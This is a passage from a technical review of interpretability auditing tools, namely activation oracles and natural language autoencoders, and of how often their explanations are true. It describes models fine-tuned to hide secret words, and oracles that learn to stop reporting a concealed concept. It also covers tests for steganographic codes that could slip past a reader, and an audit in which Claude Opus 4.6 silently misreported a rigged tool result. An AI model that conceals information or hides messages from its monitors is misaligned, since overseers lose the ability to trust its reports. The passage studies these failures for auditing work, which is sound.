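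Hallucination got worse at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions encouraging more specific claims. Excluding that step, the score for avoiding hallucination rose steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score is an average of four tests, not the share of claims that were true. One test checks only whether the answer is obviously wrong, and another checks whether the oracle can identify the subject area (an earlier oracle had confused ice cubes with hen houses). The score for specific answers rose from a very low 0.076 to 0.205, where chance is again zero. Bauer and colleagues consider the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

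They also dispute some of the negative results. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which hides information in the underlying scores. On the AObench sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83. This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because the earlier 0.60 was also an AUROC, though from only about 20 prompts. Results also depend on the number of activations. When explaining why a model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the final token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It began to score higher than a text-only control between 20 and 50 tokens.

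The text-only control is also a problem for the improved oracles. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective, but gave it the full preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this only once, early in the project, and say they are too uncertain about the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would have no advantage over a text-only model for monitoring a model whose transcript the auditor can read. It could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, and help audit a model that differs from the oracle's base.

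### Can an auditor tell which answers to trust?

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if users could tell which answers to doubt. One easy way to check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In Bauer and colleagues' tests on the taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

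*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this idea against four others. It is separate from the study of position selection, which Torrielli also led. It used oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and tested each on twenty taboo models with 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, for 6,000 cases per oracle.

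The design has a built-in control. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all twenty words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. Every method exceeded 5% on every oracle.

The study measures calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

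Here $N$ is the total number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. If an oracle's confidence were always 80% and it was right 60% of the time, its ECE would be 0.20. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The ranges below cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
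| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

Scoring the candidates directly worked best. The most confident half of those answers was at least 90% correct on every oracle. For free-text answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among samples, which had an expected calibration error of 0.057 on Qwen3-8B at the default sampling temperature (which controls how much the samples vary). The best temperature differs between oracles, and five words with known answers are enough to choose it.

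The oracles' written confidence scores were useless. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time. For a Qwen3.6-27B model hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one, while agreement among samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The wrong answers also show how strongly a question can influence an oracle's answer. Between 98% and 100% of them named none of the twenty candidate words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and the word often came from the question itself. In a third to a half of these cases, scoring the candidates found the right word, so the oracle had extracted usable information but answered with more generic words.

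The best method requires a list of possible answers, though, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. In that situation, the confidence score is most useful for deciding which answers to check by hand first. The study also did not test open questions about a model's reasoning, and scores that are well calibrated on taboo words may not be well calibrated on those questions.

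### Oracles that stop reporting a concept

Researchers trained the oracles in these studies on an original model's activations, then applied them to that model or to fine-tuned copies of it. An auditor who suspects a particular model might instead train an oracle on that model, expecting it to become a specialist. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this approach in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026). They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate oracle on each copy. An oracle trained on a model that hid a word became worse at recovering that word.

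The figures below are for models that give the user helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on the taboo game. Each figure is how often an oracle named the exact word from activations taken while the model was giving a hint.

| Hidden word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on models hiding other words | Oracle trained on the model hiding this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 94% | 78% | 45% |
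| flag | 96% | 83% | 47% |
| leaf | 90% | 49% | 14% |
| moon | 94% | 82% | 46% |
| wave | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Average | 94% | 71% | 35% |

Part of the drop is general, since training on any taboo model caused an average loss of 23 points. The further loss of 36 points is specific to the word and similar for all five (33 to 39 points). In a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave low probability to "leaf" and much more to "moon". The oracle trained on "moon" gave less probability to "moon" than the other oracles did. Which word gets too little probability therefore depends on what the oracle was trained on.

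The size of the effect varies widely with the set-up. When half the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, the averages for hints were 78%, 73% and 66%. For models trained to refuse questions about the secret, the averages were 44%, 39% and 37%, and when the secret word was "wave", the matching oracle did slightly better than the oracles trained on models with other secret words.

Hints can also make an oracle look better than it is, because a reader could guess the word from the text of a good hint. Bersia and Gaintseva also tested a stricter condition in which every model gave the same neutral reply, such as "I understand." For the hint-giving models trained with half ordinary data, the oracle trained on the original model still recovered the word 84% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding other words recovered it 33% of the time, and the matching oracle 15%. The 84% result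 is some of the best evidence that an oracle can read more than the text. But for models that refuse, even the oracle trained on the original model recovered almost nothing from neutral replies.

To find out whether the information was still present, Bersia and Gaintseva fitted probes to the oracles' own activations. While an oracle was reading hints, a probe near its final layer was about 93% accurate at identifying which of the five words the audited model was hiding, compared with 94% in the original oracle and 20% by chance. Yet when they converted the same activations into word scores, the median rank of "leaf" fell from 3 in the original oracle to 8,788 in the one trained on "leaf". The probe may have recognised individual models by some other trait, however, because the same ten audited models appeared in the training and test data.

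An intervention gives more direct evidence. Removing training's changes to only layers 18 to 23 of the oracle raised the probability of the hidden word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. This recovered only part of the lost probability, and each figure is based on 20 samples, but it suggests that training had made the middle layers steer the answer away from the word.

The affected oracles often remained confident. On one set of hints about "leaf", the matching oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 86% and "leaf" only 28%. An auditor looking for low confidence would have missed the problem, and the calibration study included no oracles trained in this way. The experiment covers one base model and an artificial secret, so its results may not extend to concealed goals or other training methods. Where they do, it is safer to use an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it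 learned to conceal anything, but an auditor may not have one.

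## Claude Opus 4.6: checking claims against the source text

Planted secrets give an auditor a known answer, but they require training a special model. Comparing each claim in an explanation with the text the model had read takes less work and can be done for any model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Support rates for themes, names and details

The researchers ran the NLA on ordinary documents similar to those used to pretrain language models. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims in each explanation that could be checked against the source text and judged whether the text supported them. It also labelled how specific each claim was and how closely it related to the text's content.

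The judge sorted claims into three levels. Thematic claims describe what the text is about, entity claims name someone or something in it, and detail claims give particulars such as an alleged quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the support rates in a chart. The values below come from *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), a study of how much NLAs depend on their warm start.

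| Level | Example | Share the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The NLA's overall hit rate depends on the mix of claims in its explanations. An explanation with two thematic claims, three entity claims and five details would have an expected hit rate of (2 × 64% + 3 × 28% + 5 × 24%)/10, or 33%. With five thematic claims, three entity claims and two details, it would be 45%. Comparisons between NLAs should therefore use separate hit rates for thematic claims, entity claims and details.

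Even at the best level, the source text supported only 64% of claims. Some of that 64% may come from claims like "formal historical writing", which fit many documents. A mismatched control, which scores the same explanations against unrelated texts, would show how much.

The judge, Haiku 4.5, adds some uncertainty because, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as generally reliable, they say it miscategorises some claims. Random mistakes would make the levels look more alike than they are. Suppose the true rates were 64% for themes and 24% for details, and the judge gave the wrong verdict on one claim in ten. The measured rates would then be about 61% and 29%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 32. A judge that was too lenient with vague claims would instead widen the gap by making themes look more reliable than they are.

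### A text about Korean historical records

One document in the audit was about Korean historical records. The verbalizer correctly identified the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty. It also wrote that the text referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. The annals are real and famous, but the title does not appear in the document.

The false claim is a reasonable guess for someone who knows the subject but can't see the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were, like this one, at least somewhat related to the text and not entirely made up. In another example, a text refers to a dynasty and the explanation wrongly names one of its kings. Such errors would matter little to an auditor who wanted to know what subject the model was processing, but they would mislead one who wanted to know which documents an agent had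 opened or whose name it had read.

Details may do worse partly because a single activation doesn't contain many of them. In an audit of a released NLA, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) decoded specifics of the input from one position with only about 6% accuracy, after correction for chance. It decoded the gist with up to 50% accuracy, but from activations averaged over positions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Claude's activations are similar, a verbalizer that writes several detailed paragraphs about one activation has to guess many of the details.

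### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether repetition could help an auditor judge claims that can't be checked directly. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, took the claims in the explanation of the final token, and counted how many of the nine earlier explanations contained each claim. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

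This tendency holds across many claims, but a recurring claim can still be more likely false than true. If 24 of 100 detail claims are true, and 60% of the true ones recur but only 30% of the false ones do, then about 14 true claims and 23 false ones recur. (The two recurrence rates are invented.) Recurrence then raises the chance that a detail is true from 24% to 39%, which is useful for deciding what to investigate but not enough to believe the claim.

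Neighbouring explanations are also not independent, because the last ten activations reflect almost the same preceding text and the same verbalizer describes all of them. If it tends to mention the Sillok whenever it detects Korean history, it may do so ten times in a row. The check also requires ten explanations instead of one.

### Deleting a claim and rebuilding the activation

Another possible sign comes from the reconstructor. If a claim doesn't reflect the activation, then in theory it should contribute little to rebuilding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time, passed the shortened text to the reconstructor and measured the change in error. For an activation $h$, an explanation $z$ and a claim $c$, we can write this as

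$$\Delta(c) = \lVert h - AR(z \setminus c) \rVert_2^2 - \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $z \setminus c$ is the explanation without the claim. A large positive value means that the reconstructor was relying on the claim. A value near zero means that the claim made no difference, and a negative value means that the reconstruction improved without it.

Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences held on average but not reliably within individual transcripts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak verifier of single claims.

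Some of the noise probably comes from repetition within an explanation. If two paragraphs both identify the text as Korean history, deleting either one may change very little, even though both are correct. A low score can therefore mean that a claim is redundant rather than false.

True claims have the highest importance, followed by related false claims and then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld object that we would see the same order if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the text and not to whether it is true. The mention of "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is false, but it still indicates that the activation has to do with Korea, a royal court and official records. An auditor who used $\Delta$ as a filter would tend to discard the off-topic inventions and keep the plausible ones, which are harder for a reader to catch. Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion by giving a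 reconstructor pairs of accounts that differed in one claim.

### Agreement with SAE features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations against the activation itself by scoring whether SAE features supported them. They generally found strong agreement, even though many of the explanations' specific claims were inaccurate.

These two findings are compatible because SAE features tend to capture broad concepts. If the features active on the Korean text were labeled "Korean history" and "archival documents", they would clearly support the thematic claim. A lenient judge would probably also accept the mention of the Sillok, since it is an archival document from Korean history. A strict judge might require a feature for the Sillok itself, but would then also reject true details for which the SAE has no feature.

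Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in specificity makes agreement hard to measure precisely. The SAE comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that the broad themes are present in the activations, but weak evidence about names, quotations and other details. Scoring each explanation against the features of a different activation would show how much of the agreement comes from generic wording.

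### Rewording explanations to look for hidden codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop steganography, a private code that carries information through word order or odd phrasing that means nothing to a human reader. The reconstruction could then be excellent even if the plain meaning of the explanation were irrelevant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations contain a code that depends on exact wording by rewriting them and measuring how much FVE fell. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French should destroy such a code while keeping the meaning. These changes caused only small drops, and the drops did not grow over training. Denamganaï found much the same for a released open-model NLA. When a model that had no part in the training rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance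 to the one made from a different activation's explanation.

Two other rewrites did reduce FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't regard this as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites discard information. That seems right, but at least one of any two contradictory claims must be false, so some of the material that helped reconstruction may have been false.

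The rewording tests also preserve invented details. A French translation of the Korean explanation would still name the Sillok. If the verbalizer regularly produced one kind of false detail for one kind of text, the reconstructor could learn to use that pattern, and paraphrasing would not remove it. Zhang and Turner suggest this as one way an NLA could reconstruct activations well from mostly false statements. The tests make it unlikely that the wording contains a code, but they don't show that the reconstructor uses claims because they are true.

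### Why training did not reduce the false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored explanations from different points in training. As training progressed, the explanations became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the model's behaviour, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6. Writing quality declined steadily, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat.

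The decline in writing quality is unsurprising, since the reward does not favour good writing, but it may be partly avoidable. The Claude verbalizers' reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and some scores fell slightly, but writing quality and coherence were substantially better at the same FVE.

The flat rate of false claims is harder to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that further training might be expected to favour true claims if they help reconstruction more than false ones do. One reason it might not is that training rewards the verbalizer for the explanation as a whole. A false claim that points towards the right subject can still improve the score, and an irrelevant one may lower it too little for training to remove the claim.

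Reinforcement learning may itself cause confabulation if false claims help reconstruction and training rewards the verbalizer for writing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it less likely that training directly encourages confabulation, because the confabulation rate did not rise. This argument applies only to the Claude NLAs, since confabulation did rise in the open models studied by Lek and colleagues and by Zhang and Turner.

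We would also expect a flat rate if the verbalizer had learned to confabulate during the warm start and reinforcement learning had not corrected it. The prompt for the warm-start summaries told Claude Opus 4.5 to be precise and invited it to include specific examples from the text. The verbalizer had only an activation to work from instead of the text, so it may have learned to supply a quotation whether or not the activation contained one. Bauer and colleagues attributed guessing by activation oracles to a similar mismatch.

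The verbalizer is also a full language model with extensive knowledge of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method because the verbalizer can infer things that are not in the activation. If it detects Korean court history, for example, it can draw on its own knowledge of which annals and kings usually come up. This would explain why the errors are plausible, though the audit did not separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the content of the activation.

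At least some of the problem seems fixable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report extensions that reduce the number of false claims. Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA study.

### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and seeking independent corroboration before fully trusting a finding. Its researchers give a specific claim more weight when it recurs over several tokens, and they check factual claims against the original text where they can. Thematic claims had higher support rates than specific ones, which favours this approach, but many thematic claims were still wrong.

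An investigation from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before release illustrates the approach. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations across the transcript repeatedly described the model as having worked out 491 in advance and going back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

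They then tested the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything, and it outcompeted a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. This supports the claim that the model had computed its answer early and relied on it. It is much weaker evidence for the interpretation of the deception references, which rests mainly on where they appeared in the transcript.

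### Claims that the source text cannot settle

The audit covers one NLA and one kind of text. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs was pretraining-like, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Auditors mostly care about conversations and long agent transcripts, where the support rates could be quite different.

A more basic limitation is that a claim can be false about the text and still reveal something about the model. In the rhyming couplet about a carrot, the first line ends with "grab it", and Opus 4.6 ends the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activation at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The explanation included the claim that the final token was "rabbit" followed by a line break. A judge with the source text would have to mark this false, because the word "rabbit" had not appeared yet.

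The rabbit was nevertheless the most informative part of the explanation. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the line break. At sufficient strength, this stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the completions were odd, but it is causal evidence that the activation carried information about the coming rhyme.

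The same explanation contained the invented quotation about a white jacket. The source text supports neither the quotation nor the rabbit, so a check against the text alone would put them in the same category, although only the rabbit had a demonstrated connection to what the model did next. Some of the unsupported claims behind the low support rates for entities and details may have a similar connection, but the audit doesn't show how many.

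The audit did not cover claims about what the model thinks, so the 64%, 28% and 24% can't be applied to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it natural to doubt these claims too, given how often the verifiable ones are false. "The model suspects a test" is broad, like a theme, but the source text could support it only if the model had already written down its suspicion. To study such claims, the researchers changed how much a situation looked like a test and measured whether the explanations changed with it.

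## Four released autoencoders scored by three separate judges

Outside researchers can't repeat the Opus 4.6 audit, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. But they can audit the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models, as Lek and colleagues did. They judged separately how much a reader can work out from an explanation and whether its statements are true. An explanation with every name wrong may still reveal the topic, language and tone of a text.

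### What each judge may see

Lek and colleagues score usefulness, source support and writing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judges all three, but it receives different material for each.

| Score | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The explanation, a question and the possible answers | One answer |
| Source support | The explanation and the source text | A verdict on each claim, with quoted evidence |
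| Writing | The explanation only | A list of defects, each with the words at fault |

These limits keep one quality from affecting the score for another. If the judge had the source text, it could ignore the explanation when answering the usefulness questions, and it might mark down a clear sentence for being false when assessing the writing.

The usefulness score covers three kinds of task. In the first, which consists of twelve classification tasks with 112 texts each, the judge answers questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic, its tense or whether a certain name appears. In the second, the judge picks the true next 32 tokens of a text from ten candidates. In the third, it predicts whether the audited model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification in 248 chat conversations. This last task is measured by macro-F1, which scores each outcome on both missed cases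 and false alarms, then averages the three scores so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on such tests, so a high usefulness score does not show that an explanation adds information beyond the text.

Besides the labels supported, contradicted and unsupported, the source-support judge has a fourth, "not assessed", for predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation. Assertion risk is the share of assessed claims that fail:

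$$\text{assertion risk} = \frac{\text{contradicted} + \text{unsupported}}{\text{supported} + \text{contradicted} + \text{unsupported}}$$

The hit rate over all assessed claims is one minus this number. A second measure, confabulated token coverage, is the share of the explanation's tokens that belong to failed claims. Despite its name, it does not measure how much of the activation's content an explanation mentions.

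Suppose a 120-token explanation contains ten assessed claims, and the seven that fail take up 48 tokens. Its assertion risk is 70%, its hit rate is 30% and its confabulated token coverage is 40%. Token coverage can be much lower than assertion risk if the false claims are short. It can also be lower if many of the tokens are in predictions, which count towards the explanation's length but never as confabulation.

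One explanation from a Qwen NLA failed on both source support and writing. The source text gives "Jonn Hart" as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The explanation correctly describes a text that reveals someone's real name, but it gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The judge marked these names as contradicted when it had the source text, and flagged a coherence defect when it didn't, because the three names are incompatible. A reader who only needed to know whether the text names a person would still have got the right answer.

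### Telling Alice from Bob

An explanation that conveys only the topic can easily do well on some of the usefulness tasks, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. It compares each explanation with a hard negative, the explanation of a closely related text that has a different answer to the same question. In their example, the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. The two texts share their topic and nearly all their words, so only an explanation that preserves who did what can help.

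The score, called hard-negative separation, is a log-probability ratio:

$$\text{separation} = \log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation of the right text and $z_{\text{hard}}$, the hard negative, is the explanation of the other text. Suppose the correct answer is "Alice", and the judge gives it a probability of 0.9 after reading the matched explanation and 0.2 after reading the hard negative. The separation is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5 nats (natural-log units). If both explanations mention only that someone lent a book, the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.5 each time and the separation is zero.

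The full test has 658 pairs of texts. At the end of the warm start, the average separation for three retrained NLAs was 0.6 to 1.1 nats. It rose to 1.2 to 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates of reinforcement learning, so this training made the explanations more specific to their texts.

These averages need careful interpretation because most of the separation comes from the hard negatives. Lek and colleagues split the score into the gain from reading the matched explanation instead of none, and the penalty from reading the wrong one. In the example, the gain is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the penalty is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. Since the judge starts from a 50% guess, the gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit. A few very confident explanations can therefore raise the average separation a lot.

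The gain rose from between 0.19 and 0.29 nats to between 0.31 and 0.49, which means the judge's typical confidence in the right answer went from about 60–67% to 68–82%. This is a real improvement, but it still leaves plenty of doubt about who lent the book.

### Scores for the released NLAs

All four released NLAs produced explanations that were useful and mostly false.

| Audited model | Classification | True continuation | Response behaviour (macro-F1) | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage |
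|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The corresponding hit rates ranged from 7.4% for Qwen to 23.7% for Gemma-3-27B. More than half of the tokens in these explanations belonged to claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. The explanations also averaged about two writing defects each.

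A judge could pick the right continuation 98% of the time from explanations in which more than nine in ten assessed claims fail. Picking one continuation out of ten may take little more than the general subject and the last few words, which an explanation can convey while getting everything else wrong. Explanations also often predict the next words directly. The judge can use those predictions to choose a continuation, but they do not count toward the assertion risk because the judge does not assess them, so the two scores partly measure different sentences.

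The assertion risk may also be higher on these texts than it would be on others. Lek and colleagues measured it on the source texts for the classification tasks, and at least some of these, like the one about Jonn Hart, are very short. A single sentence supports only a few claims, but the verbalizer can write up to 150 tokens about it. The rates are reasonable evidence that the released verbalizers invent a great deal, but the exact percentages may not apply to longer texts.

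All the verdicts come from one judge model. It must quote its evidence, which makes a "supported" or "contradicted" verdict easy to check. This rule gives less protection against a judge that is too quick to call a claim unsupported, because the judge has nothing to quote when evidence is missing.

### Better reconstruction came with more confabulation

To see how explanations change during training, Lek and colleagues used Anthropic's recipe to train new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, another open model. They scored each NLA every 100 updates, up to 1,600. FVE reached about 0.75, close to that of the released NLAs. As reconstruction improved, assertion risk and writing defects increased.

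The finished NLAs scored similarly to the released ones, with classification accuracy of 77.5% to 84.2% and assertion risk of 77.8% to 83.7%. Only Qwen and Gemma had both a released and a retrained NLA, and the retrained one had lower assertion risk, by 9 points for Qwen and 5 for Gemma. The training recipes differed slightly. A Qwen model wrote the new warm-start summaries, and all the new training texts were web documents, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning for the open models gave half the weight to chat data. Either difference could affect how much a verbalizer invents.

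Lek and colleagues summarize the trend with a correlation between FVE and a "confabulation index", which was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index is

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

where $R$ is assertion risk, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. Half of the index therefore measures bad writing, and in practice this half probably accounts for most of the change. Suppose assertion risk goes from 70% to 80% and writing defects go from 0.6 to 1.5, which is roughly the size of the changes that Lek and colleagues report. The index rises from 1 to 1.82, and 0.75 of that 0.82 increase comes from the writing defects. Assertion risk did increase, but the three correlations say little about how closely it followed FVE.

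A correlation over a training run is also weak evidence of a causal link. Any two quantities that drift in one direction during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) recounts how Yule showed in 1926 that even independent time series can have large correlations, which he called "nonsense correlations". The checkpoints of one run are not independent observations either, since each starts from the one before it.

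The same correlations appeared in three models from different developers, so someone who trains an NLA with this recipe and keeps the checkpoint with the best FVE should expect more false claims than at the start of training. But the correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires confabulation. In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, FVE rose while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether the link is necessary. A better test is to change the reward and see whether the trend changes.

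### Flow-NLA and the four directions

Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward overlooks some of the information an explanation can give. The reconstructor has to commit to a single activation, and its best choice depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. For activations of length one, the smallest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert_2 = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H - u \rVert_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2$$

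where $H$ is the activation, $u$ is the reconstruction and $\mu(z)$ is that average.

In their example, the activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length one pointing right, left, up or down. An explanation that correctly describes the arrow as horizontal rules out two of the four. But right and left average to zero, just as all four do, so the smallest expected error is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses "right" after reading the explanation, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it makes the same guess without the explanation, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

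Flow-NLA, the proposed remedy, gives the reconstructor a different job. It receives a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation, and has to remove the noise:

$$x_t = a_t H + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the signal and the noise the copy contains.

Suppose the true arrow points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy, rescaled by $a_t$, lies at (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to "up" as to "right". At the example's noise level ($b_t/a_t = 0.6$), the best estimate without an explanation is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", and the remaining alternative, "left", is far from the noisy copy. The best estimate therefore moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01, so the explanation now earns a reward.

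Flow-NLA sums this benefit over many noise levels. With almost no noise, the activation can be recovered from the copy whatever the explanation contains, and with almost pure noise, only the average matters, as in the standard reward. Most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between. Over the whole range, the "horizontal" explanation scores about 0.69 nats (log 2) higher than an uninformative one, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

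This argument shows that the new reward can detect more information, but not that the verbalizer will convey that information in true statements. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording, so experiments are needed to test whether confabulation falls.

### What Flow-NLA changed

Lek and colleagues trained a Flow-NLA for each of the three models and compared it with their own NLA trained on the standard reward. For each run, they chose the checkpoint with the highest usefulness between updates 1,300 and 1,600. The usefulness column below is the plain average of the three usefulness scores.

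| Audited model | Reward | Usefulness | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 84.1% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 83.3% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 87.6% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 88.3% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 82.4% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
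| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 81.1% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Usefulness changed by little more than a point in either direction. Assertion risk was 12 points lower for Qwen, 17 for Gemma and 9 for Apertus, and writing defects fell by at least a third. This is the study's best evidence that an NLA can become more useful without confabulating more.

Much of Flow-NLA's advantage over the standard reward comes from avoiding deterioration. Over the second half of training, assertion risk and confabulated token coverage stayed near or below their levels after the warm start under Flow-NLA, but rose by up to 11 points under the standard reward. Writing defects increased under both, by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation under Flow-NLA and by 0.71 to 1.00 under the standard reward. The best result, for Gemma, still has an assertion risk of 60.8%, meaning that about three in five assessed claims fail.

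A verbalizer can also lower its assertion risk by making vaguer claims. Bazzani and Mossing ran into this problem when they rewarded a judge's verdicts throughout training. The hard-negative test partly checks Flow-NLA for this, because vaguer explanations should separate similar texts less well. For Apertus, the new reward did not change either part of the separation. The penalty from the wrong explanation was 0.10 nats lower for Qwen and 0.16 nats lower for Gemma, which is small compared with late-training penalties of 0.91 to 1.86. Vagueness seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but separate hit rates for themes, names and details would test this more directly.

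It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reward. Flow-NLA's reconstructor needs a different warm start because it has to learn to remove noise. Lek and colleagues also score explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor, while the standard recipe uses only the current version. The average makes scoring steadier, which might by itself reduce the pressure towards odd wording. They add that differences in how they ran the models limit what they can attribute to the reward alone. Training a standard NLA with the same running average would be a simple way to narrow this down.

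### Unsupported by the text, but perhaps present in the activation

The main doubt about these error rates is that a claim the source text does not support might still reflect something the model has computed, as in the example of the rabbit in the carrot couplet.

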